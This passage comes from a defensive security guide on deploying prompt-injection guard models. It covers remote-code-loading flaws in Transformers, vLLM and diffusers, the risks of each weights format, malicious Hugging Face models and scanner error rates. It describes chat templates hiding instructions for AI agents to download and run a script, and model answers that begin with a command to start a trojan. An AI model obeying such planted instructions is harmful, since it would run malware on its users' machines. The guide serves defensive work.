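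AgentGuard compared the raw scores of the two versions and found a maximum difference of about 0.00001. The effect on a verdict is tiny. With two labels, the probability of injection depends only on the difference *d* between the two raw scores:

P(injection) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the raw scores are each off by 0.00001, in opposite directions, *d* changes by 0.00002. The curve is steepest at a probability of 0.5, where its slope is 1/4, so the probability changes by at most 0.000005. Only a message almost exactly on the threshold could get a different verdict.

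Compression can cause larger differences. AgentGuard also has a 369 MB half-precision file, and measured no difference in probability to four decimal places. ASD492's similar conversion of another detector, in *pi-detector*, needed 77 extra steps to switch between number formats. Its raw scores differed from the full-precision ones by about 0.6%, but the predicted label stayed the same on every sample tested. The smaller file failed in one of the two browser environments, so ASD492 supplied a full-precision copy for that environment.

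An operator who exports a guard should therefore test the exact file and runtime that will go into production, and compare them with the original at the same threshold. mozilla.ai's *InjecGuard* page describes a wrapper that blocks a message if "injection" is the more likely label, meaning its probability is above 0.5. AgentGuard recommends blocking at 0.9, because the lower threshold stops too many harmless messages. If both models gave a message a score of 0.7, the wrapper would block it and AgentGuard's setup would let it through.

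The tokenizer is another source of mistakes, since the ONNX file doesn't contain it. AgentGuard warns that some software adds the start marker automatically. If the engineer's code adds it too, the guard receives two markers instead of one.

#### Asking for the code upstream

If the publisher gets its code merged into Transformers, the library's maintainers review it and every operator can turn the trust setting off. This happened with Nomic AI's search model. Merging may take a long time, though, and maintainers have little reason to accept an architecture that only one small guard uses. RavenGuard would have a stronger case than PIGuard because its design is new.

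An easier option for PIGuard would be to ask its developer to train a version with the standard DeBERTa classifier and publish it without bundled code. Operators would have to repeat their accuracy tests on the new weights, but they would not have to wait for a change to Transformers.

#### Choosing another guard

An operator who refuses bundled code may not lose any accuracy. The developer Pritesh-2711 built two detectors of personal information on DeBERTa. *piibench-deberta-sch* has a custom design and requires the trust setting, while *PIIBench Direct Fine-Tuned DeBERTa* uses a standard class and doesn't. The standard model did better in the full test on held-out data, and the developer selected it as the final version.

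That is one developer's comparison on one task, and a custom design could well do better on another. But it's a good reason to include at least one guard with a standard design in any evaluation. A company considering PIGuard could, for example, test it against Llama Prompt Guard 2 on the same attacks and harmless messages. If the two perform about equally well, the company can choose Meta's guard and avoid reviewing bundled code at every update. If PIGuard is clearly better on the company's traffic, its code is short enough to be worth rewriting.

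## When refusing bundled code does not stop it from running

An operator who picks a guard without bundled code, such as Llama Prompt Guard 2, can leave the trust setting off, but whether the loader then runs only the library's own code depends on the library. The setting is a value that the loading software should check before it runs downloaded Python. The operating system doesn't enforce it as it would a file permission, so the setting has no effect on any part of the software that skips the check.

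Researchers have found such gaps in Transformers, in the serving engine vLLM and in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio. The CVE numbers below refer to entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. All of these gaps require the operator to load a hostile or altered repository, so a company that runs only a genuine, pinned guard has little exposure. The risk is higher before a guard is chosen, when an engineer tries several unfamiliar ones on a laptop with cloud credentials and assumes that turning the setting off prevents anyone else's code from running.

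### An optional package that fetched code

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes CVE-2026-4372, the most serious case in Transformers. Kernels are small programs that speed up calculations on a graphics processor. If an optional package named `kernels` is installed, Transformers can download these programs from the hub as Python packages. A model's `config.json` could name one, and Transformers would download and run it without checking the trust setting. The model then loaded normally, with no warning. A hostile guard could have exploited this with safetensors weights, no Python files and no `custom_code` tag.

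Version 4.56.0, released on August 29, 2025, introduced the flaw, and version 5.3.0 fixed it on March 4, 2026. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in that period. Far fewer machines were exposed, because the attack also needed the `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same months. Pluto replies that this package is common on GPU servers, which hold the most valuable credentials. That may be true, but Pluto also claims that every GPU setup includes the package, which is hard to reconcile with the package having less than 1% as many downloads as the vulnerable versions. Neither figure is a count of machines, since one download can go into an image that runs on hundreds of servers.

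Version 5.3.0 ignores the dangerous field in downloaded configuration files and requires the trust setting for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's own kernel collection. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones requires the developers to think of every dangerous field in advance.

Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-4372*, includes a May 26, 2026 assessment by the US agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total". But Pluto published its working demonstration nine days later, and an attack that shows no warning could easily go unreported.

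### A file that overruled the operator

CVE-2026-5241 concerns LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue relies on a second model, whose settings are in the same configuration file. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, Transformers took the trust setting for the second model from the downloaded file, even if the operator had explicitly turned trust off.

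A company that has never used LightGlue could still be affected, because Transformers reads the model type from the repository's configuration. OSV lists only version 5.2.0 as affected, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists every version before 5.5.0, the first fixed release. GitLab's range is safer to follow. VulDB, another catalogue, listed no available exploit.

A product the company bought may also contain the vulnerable library. The change history on NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* shows that Red Hat listed several AI products as affected, including its inference server. The first link to a Red Hat fix appeared there on July 2, about a month after the flaw became public. An operator who runs a guard in a vendor's container image has to wait for a new image or replace the library in the current one.

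### A check in the wrong place

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces three CVE entries in diffusers to one design mistake. The library checked the trust setting while downloading a repository, but decided what code to run in a later step. If the later step found code the download step had missed, it ran that code without permission.

This happened in several ways. In CVE-2026-44827, the two steps used different rules to recognise custom code. To exploit CVE-2026-45804, an attacker had to change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two requests. The attack worked only on a fresh download, and pinning a commit should prevent it because both requests then fetch the same version. In CVE-2026-44513, the code came from a second repository or a local folder, which the check didn't cover.

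Zaban and Shani reported the first two flaws on March 19, 2026. Hugging Face fixed all three in diffusers 0.38.0 at the end of April, and the researchers published their account on July 27. They describe no attacks on users. A text guard doesn't need diffusers, but a company that generates images might have installed both in one environment. Malicious code bundled with an image model could then access whatever the guard can access.

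The researchers found a related weakness in Transformers that affects operators who turn the setting on. Some loading functions looked up the newest version of a repository twice, once for the configuration and again for the code. If someone using the publisher's account changed the code in between, the library printed a warning but still ran the new version. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem. Release 5.22.0, from October 29, passes the `code_revision` pin to every loader behind the library's high-level `pipeline` function, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The notes don't connect this change to the researchers' report, but they suggest that operators who set that pin through a pipeline on an older release should check which version of the code they received.

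Until a June 2026 change, Transformers also ran custom text-generation code from a local folder without requiring the trust setting, if the caller had pointed the `custom_generate` option at that folder. Hugging Face explains that the library had treated anything on the local disk as trusted. It now requires the setting for local folders as well. This matters to operators who keep private copies of guards, because those copies can contain third-party code.

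### Three patches for vLLM

Operators who serve Qwen3Guard-Gen through vLLM can leave the trust setting off, and may have chosen that guard for this reason. In older versions of vLLM, however, leaving the setting off didn't fully protect them.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* describes CVE-2025-66448, in which the configuration for one NVIDIA vision model could point to code in another repository. vLLM ran that code even when the setting that allows bundled code was off. The developers fixed this in version 0.11.1, but a broader flaw, CVE-2026-22807, remained. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026), vLLM also ran code named in `auto_map` entries while choosing a model class, whether the model came from the hub or a local folder. The code ran at start-up, before the server accepted any requests, so a firewall around the server's public interface would not have helped.

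Version 0.14.0 fixed that flaw but left another. Two model files, for NVIDIA's Nemotron VL and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had the trust setting permanently on for some of their components. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that both earlier patches missed these settings because they were in different parts of the program. Version 0.18.0 fixed the remaining flaw. It has two CVE numbers, which could mislead an operator who finds only one. CVE-2026-27893 covers versions 0.10.1 to 0.17.1, but the later record, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), names only 0.14.1. None of these advisories mentions an attack.

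### The shared cause

In most of these cases, the software let an unapproved configuration file determine what was loaded. The file could name a kernel, point to another repository or set the permission itself. In the other cases, the software checked one thing and loaded another, or skipped the check because it trusted a folder or a particular model. PyTorch's option for opening weights files safely failed in a similar way in 2025.

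`config.json` therefore belongs in the operator's review even if the repository has no Python files. Searching the company's code for `trust_remote_code=True` can't find every case, because these flaws don't require anyone at the company to turn the setting on.

The most reliable fix is to put the check where the code runs, so that every route to running the code goes through it. Hugging Face did this in diffusers 0.38.0. vLLM's developers at first closed individual routes and needed three rounds of fixes.

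Attackers don't seem to have needed these flaws so far, since the known campaigns relied mainly on people who ran a script or turned on the setting themselves. If more companies refuse bundled code, attackers will have more reason to look for ways around the refusal.

### Fixed in March, announced in May

Pluto reported the flaw on February 23, 2026 through huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws, where an automated system wrongly closed the report as a duplicate. Pluto then contacted Hugging Face through GitHub, and the fixed version came out on March 4, nine days after the first report. But the release notes mentioned the fix only briefly, among other kernel repairs, and didn't include a CVE number, a severity or any reference to the trust setting. The CVE record appeared on May 24, 81 days after the fix. Pluto published its account on June 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical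 Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

This delay is worst for operators who pin old versions, because many of them wait for a security notice before upgrading. Vulnerability scanners compare installed versions with published records, so they would have missed this flaw for 81 days. Anyone could read the proposed fix on GitHub from March 2, under a title that called it a security issue, so an attacker who was watching could have learned of the flaw before these operators did.

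A quiet release gives users some time to upgrade before the details spread, but in this case many didn't upgrade. Downloads of fixed versions did not overtake those of vulnerable ones until April 5, and nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. A short notice with a severity rating and no technical detail would have given operators a reason to upgrade without helping attackers much.

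Each upgrade needs testing before it is installed, because a new release can introduce faults of its own. Transformers versions 4.52 to 4.56.2 checked for permission before downloading custom generation code, but version 4.57.0 downloaded the code first, which led to the CERT/CC note of September 2026. In October, version 5.21.0 broke the loading of bundled code in vLLM, and Hugging Face took three days to fix it.

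Qwen's streaming guard is harder to secure because it doesn't work with Transformers 5, and none of these advisories lists a fixed 4.x release. Pluto reports that versions before 4.56.0 never had the kernel flaw, but OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, so a scanner may flag the older versions anyway. The operator can run this guard in a separate environment without the `kernels` package and load no other models there. This guard needs the trust setting on, so bypassing the setting would give its publisher little extra power, but an unfamiliar model loaded in the same environment could exploit a bypass.

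### Checking an installation

The table lists the versions to look for. CVE-2026-80047, the subject of the CERT/CC note, is less severe than the others because the library saved the publisher's code to disk without permission but did not run it.

| Flaw | Affected versions | What an attack needed besides a hostile repository | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | The `kernels` package | 5.3.0 |
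| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers before 5.5.0 | A configuration for the LightGlue model type | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | From 5.0.0, a caller who used `custom_generate` | 5.17.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | Nothing more | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | A fresh, unpinned download at the right moment | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | Code from a second repository or a local folder | 0.38.0 |
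| CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM before 0.11.1 | A configuration for one NVIDIA vision model | 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | Nothing more | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | A Nemotron VL or Kimi K2.5 model | 0.18.0 |

The operator can then work through these steps:

1. **Find the installed versions.** List the packages in every Python environment and container image, including images from vendors. A requirements file isn't enough, because it may give only a minimum. NeMo Guardrails' jailbreak detector, for example, accepts Transformers 5.3.0, which has the kernel fix but not the two later ones in the table.
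2. **Remove what the guard doesn't need.** For most text guards, this includes diffusers and `kernels`. The second may be there because someone installed Transformers with all its optional extras, or followed a performance tip. NewReleases' *Release v5.11.0* records that a warning for one model family now recommends installing it.
3. **Upgrade and test.** Move to a fixed version, then repeat the tests on known examples before the guard goes back into production.
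4. **Search old downloads.** Pluto's account names the configuration field that CVE-2026-4372 used. If that field appears in a downloaded `config.json`, the operator should investigate the machine that loaded the model.
5. **Follow advisories and release notes.** Advisories can change after publication. The first version of the September note, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 and no fix, so a company on 5.11.0 would have thought itself safe. The revision three weeks later included 5.11.0. Some security changes appear only in release notes, as in version 5.22.2 of November 6, which strengthened the restrictions on chat templates, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026).
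6. **Limit what a bypass can reach.** CERT/CC published Hugging Face's advice to set `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` on machines that work from files already downloaded. This should also stop a configuration file from fetching code from another repository, though it can't stop code that is already on the disk. The guard's process should hold no credentials it doesn't need, and a sandbox can contain code that gets past the setting anyway.

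## Choosing a weights format and scanning the files

Even with Transformers patched and the trust setting off, loading a guard's weights can run untrusted code if they are stored in certain formats. All six guards in the earlier table use safetensors, which avoids this problem.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order. Most create or arrange plain data, such as numbers and lists. Others import a function by name and call it with values from the file.

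Legitimate model files also rely on Python calling functions named in the file when someone opens it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that saves a model so that Python will call the library's own weight-reading function. Python doesn't check whether the named function has anything to do with models, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands. Python will call it while the file is still loading, before the operator has a model to inspect.

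Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, has no instructions of this kind. The file lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, then stores the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and doesn't need to look up any functions. Outside auditors have reviewed the format.

Security researchers have warned about pickle since at least 2011, but it can store almost any Python object, and PyTorch adopted it early. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) counted only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023. New models seem to have largely moved to other formats while people keep downloading the old ones. A well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a safe format,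 since the newer sample included pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

### What each format can still carry

| Format | Does loading run code from the file? | What else to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes, by design | Nothing limits what the code does |
| PyTorch file opened in restricted mode | Not by design | The code is still in the file and can run if another program opens it without the restriction |
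| Keras | Yes, if safe mode is off | Python functions stored as layers of the model |
| ONNX | Not by design | Requests for extra operator libraries |
| GGUF | Not by design | A chat template, and hidden data after the weights |
| Safetensors | Not by design | A chat template or Python code elsewhere in the repository |

A bug in the program that reads a file can still allow code in the file to run, whatever its format. Any of these formats can also hold weights that someone has trained to give false verdicts.

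PyTorch's `weights_only` option loads a pickle in a restricted mode that allows only a short list of approved functions. It has been the default since version 2.6, but some legitimate models need other functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files, and 15.4% contained at least one file that the restricted mode would refuse. Some libraries therefore turn the restriction off for their users. The language library flair does this, and someone who loads a flair model may never see the option. An operator should therefore search a guard library's source for `weights_only=False` as well as for the trust setting. The restricted mode also had a flaw in 2025, so using it safely requires a current version of PyTorch.

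Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a similar option called safe mode. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection such options give. They studied the source code of Keras and of Skops, a library for storing models made with the machine-learning toolkit scikit-learn. Both libraries describe a model in JSON, a text format, and both advertised safer loading. They found six new flaws, three in each library, all of which let a model file run code.

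JSON contains no code, but the libraries turned names in the JSON file into Python functions without checking them well enough, which is close to what the configuration-file flaws in Transformers and vLLM allowed. The developers of both libraries have fixed the flaws. But when Digregorio and colleagues reported the third Keras flaw, Google's security team replied that it would no longer "treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and that "models are code".

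The name "safe mode" may make users more confident than they should be. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a stranger's Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the example code had safe mode on. The sample was small, but the increase was large and consistent.

ONNX limits a model to standard operations, but developers can add others through outside libraries. An ONNX guard that requires the operator to install such a library needs the same review as bundled code. Kellas and colleagues know of no real attack that abuses ONNX, though they note that researchers have shown ways to do so in specific settings.

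GGUF is the usual format for compressed models on personal computers. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) rated 15 formats by whether an attacker could inject code that runs on loading, and listed GGUF and ONNX as secure. Attackers have since used GGUF files to distribute malware, but a person or an AI agent had to set it off.

### Malicious model files since 2024

The first widely reported count came from JFrog's 2024 article *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face with working payloads, most of them PyTorch files and most of the rest Keras. The article first describes the payloads as real and harmful, but later concludes that most were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters to show that code would run, including one that only opened the calculator on a Mac.

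A model from an account called baller423 was more serious because it gave someone else remote control of any machine that loaded it. JFrog could not establish who was behind it. The controlling address belonged to a South Korean research network. JFrog let a decoy machine connect to the attacker's server, but it received no commands for a day. A second account uploaded models with the same payload, at least one with a notice telling people not to download it. Users complained about another as if it had harmed them, and Hugging Face blocked it.

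Later in 2024, Zhao and colleagues reported a much larger search. Over about three months, they checked 705,991 models on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Their program extracted code from the model files without running it and looked for suspicious combinations, such as code that collects system details and sends them to a server. Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand. The team counted 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Keras. The total includes demonstrations that did no direct harm, so the rate of real attacks was lower.

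In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two PyTorch models that opened a remote connection for an attacker, and named the technique nullifAI. Hugging Face had not marked either model as unsafe. heise online's *Hugging Face*, a news report on the case, describes a screenshot of the scan results in which two scanners reported no problem and a third apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an attack on a specific target. They didn't imitate a popular model, and PyTorch's default loading function couldn't open them. ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and then improved its pickle scanner.

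A pickle file from March 2026 is harder to dismiss as a test. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, an account uploaded it on March 27 as part of a supposed Qwen2 model, and it gave an outsider control of the machine that opened it. Researchers reported it three days later, after 108 downloads. The weights file was only 10.2 kB, while a real language model's weights take up hundreds of megabytes or more, so anyone who checked the file list could have spotted the fake. The September campaign with fake Qwen2 models came later and relied on bundled code.

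#### The Malspark scan

Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious ones. All five held GGUF files and offered models with their built-in refusals removed. Together they had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Düzgün's title describes these downloads as "victims", but according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, nobody knows how many machines were infected.

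Two of the repositories, which had 1,946 of the downloads, came from a new account called Mir2k. Each model file contained a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that model software never reads. The models worked normally, and loading one did not start the trojan. A safetensors file can't hide data this way, because its loader rejects any file with bytes left over.

Mir2k uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 with harmless chat templates, which format each conversation for the model. On November 26, the account replaced the templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. A user who ran that command would start the trojan, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Pinning the earlier version would have kept the harmless template, but the trojan would still have been in the file.

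The other three repositories belonged to an account called timdedid and had 482 downloads. Their templates contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed them and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Neither attack would have worked through a guard in normal use, because only software reads a guard's output and a guard has no tools of its own. But an engineer who tried out such a model in a chat program on a Windows laptop would have been at risk. Many guards also use the template to present the safety policy and the conversation to the model, so an altered template could change verdicts even if the weights were untouched. Safetensors models have chat templates too, usually in a separate file, so the operator should read that file and include it in the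 hashes.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the five repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Hugging Face had disabled all of them by November 29. That day, Cornelißen found one of the malicious files still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where its page showed 173 downloads. He identified the file by its hash without downloading it.

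### How often scanners are wrong

Most model scanners read a file without running it and look for the names of functions that could do harm. Malicious files are hard to identify this way because harmless files can use the same functions. In model files, Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of one Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, and none was malicious. Attackers and researchers have also repeatedly got harmful files past the scanners.

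Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners and two restricted loaders on 252 harmless pickle models and 84 malicious ones. A scanner warns about a file, while a restricted loader opens the file but blocks any function that isn't permitted. One of the loaders was their own tool, PickleBall. It reads the source code of the library used to make a model, identifies the functions that a genuine model of that type needs, and blocks the rest.

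| Tool | Type | Harmless models flagged or refused | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner that reads the file | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 9 of 84 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the file load | 0 of 252 | 40 of 84 (47.6%) |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Restricted loader | 95 of 252 (37.7%) | 0 of 84 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 51 of 252 (20.2%) | 0 of 84 |

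Despite its 95 refusals, the restricted mode will probably load a text guard built with standard tools. All the refusals involved models from four libraries: two for image recognition, one for audio, and flair. It loaded every model from the other 12 libraries, including all 76 from sentence_transformers, a popular library for comparing texts. PickleBall accepts more models, but it is a research tool, and the team had to adjust the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them.

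The scanners' true miss rates may be higher than measured, because 82 of the 84 malicious models came from collections that earlier scanning projects had found. Files that no scanner had caught were unlikely to be in the test.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) used a different method to look for such files. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in a monitored process, records which files, network connections and programs it tries to use, and compares this behaviour with 195 known attack patterns. They ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, but they describe only two as real-world malware. One of the two gave an attacker remote control and had 108 downloads when detected, the same number as the fake Qwen2 model from March.

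They then ran four ordinary scanners on the 41 models. ModelScan detected 29% of them, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. ModelScan did far worse here than in the PickleBall test, which suggests that its miss rate depends heavily on the sample. ModelShield also can't detect a payload that does nothing while the tool is monitoring the model. It took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which would be practical for an operator with an isolated machine to run it on.

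A scanner that misses few malicious files can still be of limited use if it flags too many harmless ones. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's scan labels for 8,859 recent pickle files, of which 5,840 were marked as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. They judged all 21 "unsafe" files to be harmless. Another 685 harmless pickle files had no valid scan result. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of these 706 harmless files, or 25.1%. Fickling's 80% detection rate is much less impressive given that it flagged almost every file, because it reports any function that isn't on its approved list.

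Qin and colleagues propose DITTO, a tool that follows a pickle's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then assesses what each function is for. It caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. These results are much better, but DITTO's developers assembled the test set themselves.

#### What a "safe" label means

A label can also be wrong because no scanner supports the file's format. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded demonstrations of the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three of the demonstrations unsafe. One stayed in a queue and never got a final label. The hub labelled the other two "Safe", although none of its scanners supported their format. It also labelled two harmless Keras models unsafe because they contained a custom function, although the function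 did nothing.

Hugging Face shows the most severe result from any of its scanners. This helps when only one scanner recognises an attack, but a false alarm from one scanner can also flag a safe file. JFrog noted in 2024 that Hugging Face warned about unsafe files but still let people download them, so an automated deployment could fetch a flagged guard model without anyone seeing the warning.

Hugging Face's malware scan also covers only files under 2 GB, according to the company's documentation as cited by Cornelißen. At least one weights file in Qwen's streaming guard is over that limit. This matters little for safetensors, but a large file in another format could be labeled "safe" without a malware scan.

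In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when someone runs it on a whole hub. The Malspark scan provides numbers for an example. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives the number of GGUF repositories in that scan as 226,310. Suppose that a scanner catches all five malicious ones and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest:

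False alarms = 226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226

Share of alarms that are real = 5 / (5 + 226) ≈ 2.2%

Someone would have to investigate about 46 alarms for each real attack. The 0.1% false-alarm rate is a generous assumption. At 0.7%, the rate DITTO achieved on pickle files, the same scan would produce about 1,584 false alarms. The five attacks may also be an undercount, since they include only those Malspark found.

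Scan totals are therefore a poor measure of the number of attacks. By April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, almost 4% of 1.41 million repositories. Zhao and colleagues had confirmed malicious code in about 0.01% of the models they checked. The two counts cover different periods and different things, but most of the issues Protect AI reported were probably not attacks.

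An operator with 20 guards has far fewer files to scan than a hub. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, scanning all 20 would most likely produce no false alarms, so any alarm is worth investigating. At PickleScan's rate of about 25%, 20 harmless pickle files would produce about five false alarms, and engineers might soon start to ignore the scanner's alarms.

It is also worth working out how much a clean result should reassure the operator. Suppose that an engineer finds a pickled guard under an unfamiliar account and, before any scan, puts the chance that it is malicious at 10%. Suppose also that the scanner misses 44% of malicious files, as PickleScan did in the test by Ali and Case, and flags 25% of harmless ones. The chance that the guard is malicious despite a clean scan is:

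(0.10 × 0.44) / (0.10 × 0.44 + 0.90 × 0.75) ≈ 6%

An alarm would raise the chance from 10% to only about 20%. These results are rough, because the two error rates come from different collections of files and the 10% is invented, but they suggest that the engineer will learn more from checking the publisher or asking for a safetensors version than from this scan.

### A rule for guard weights

The simplest rule is to accept a guard's weights only as safetensors, not pickle. Most established guards already use safetensors, so the rule excludes few of them. It can also replace much of the scanning, because safetensors files can't contain the function calls that pickle scanners look for. The rule covers only the weights, so Python files in the repository still need review.

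To apply it, the operator has to check every file in the repository. Names ending in `.pkl`, `.pickle`, `.joblib`, `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin` suggest pickle but don't prove it. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 files that had suspicious endings and no valid scan result, and found that 580 did not need pickle.

Some repositories have pickle files that the guard never uses. A publisher may keep an old pickle copy of the weights next to the safetensors version. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file of training settings. The operator can delete such files from the company's private copy and confirm that the guard still loads. If the files stay, another program or an engineer may open them later.

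Sometimes the guard with the best results comes only as a pickle. The operator can first ask the publisher for a safetensors version. If none is available, an engineer can open the file once in PyTorch's restricted mode, on an isolated machine without credentials, and save the weights as safetensors. The operator then uses only the converted file, after checking that it gives the same scores as the original on a set of known examples. If the file fails to load in restricted mode, the error message usually names the blocked function. The engineer should find out why the guard needs that function before permitting it. Turning the restriction off would allow any code hidden in the file to run.

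A guard can also have safe weights but a pickled classifier. Until its 2026 update, NVIDIA's jailbreak detector combined Snowflake's large safetensors model with a small pickled classifier. An operator who checked only the large file would have concluded that the detector met the rule. PyTorch's restricted mode doesn't help with a scikit-learn classifier, because the mode accepts only blocks of numbers and simple values, and the classifier is a more complex Python object.

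Upgrading to the version with the ONNX file solves the problem for NVIDIA's detector. If a publisher offers no such version, an engineer can convert the classifier to ONNX on an isolated machine, as long as the conversion tool supports that type of classifier. scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing its models. A company with labelled examples could also train a replacement, which may be quick because these classifiers are small. If neither conversion nor retraining is possible and the company still wants the guard, it should treat the pickle like unreviewed bundled code and run it only in a sandbox.

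ONNX and GGUF are reasonable exceptions when the operator needs a converted or compressed guard. The file should come from the guard's publisher or the company's own conversion, since all five repositories in the Malspark scan came from unknown accounts. For GGUF, the operator should also read the chat template. ThreatRoundup advises teams to supply their own reviewed template when they start the model, so that the software doesn't use the one in the file.

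The safetensors-only rule can also fail if a library opens a pickle on the operator's behalf. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes such a flaw in the image library timm, which could run code from a malicious checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) if someone was persuaded to open it. A researcher reported the flaw on February 5, 2026, and the public advisory followed on July 30. Version 1.0.26 fixes it. A text guard rarely needs timm, but a guard that screens images might. An operator who allows only safetensors should still update or remove timm.

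## Controlling the packages a guard model pulls in

A guard model can bring dozens of packages onto a server, including the image library timm. Each package has its own maintainers, and someone who steals a maintainer's login may be able to publish code that runs with the guard's privileges. Using safetensors weights and carefully reviewing the code bundled with the model don't prevent this, because the malicious code arrives through the package installer.

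### How many packages one guard brings

PIGuard needs two packages directly, Transformers and PyTorch. Its developer lists 44 packages, but most of the others are probably indirect dependencies, meaning packages that Transformers, PyTorch or their dependencies need.

Toolkits that offer several guards have longer lists of dependencies. The *llm-guard* page on DepScope, an index of software packages, lists 28 for that toolkit. Twelve are required, including PyTorch and Transformers, and the other 16 are optional extras, mostly for developers. DepScope's *guardrails-ai* page lists 55, counting extras, for Guardrails AI's toolkit, which checks the inputs and outputs of language models. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has 42 entries on DepScope, which name 38 different packages. None of these figures includes indirect dependencies.

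The exact number of packages installed depends on the operating system, the chosen extras and the installation date. An operator can count them by installing the guard in an empty Python environment and listing everything the installer added.

### Two early attacks on AI packages

In December 2022, an attacker got malicious code into some PyTorch installations without breaking into PyTorch. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package called `torchtriton` from PyTorch's own package index. The attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that Python's installer, pip, downloads from by default. pip gave the attacker's package precedence over PyTorch's.

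PyTorch (2022) warned everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between December 25 and 30 about a malicious package. When imported, the package sent environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder to the attacker. PyTorch learned of the package on December 30 but published no download count. Its stable releases were not affected. PyTorch renamed its own package and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI.

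The attackers who compromised Ultralytics in December 2024 reached the project's own release process, and their four malicious versions installed a cryptocurrency miner. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* puts the package's downloads at almost 60 million, but that figure covers all versions. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours in all.

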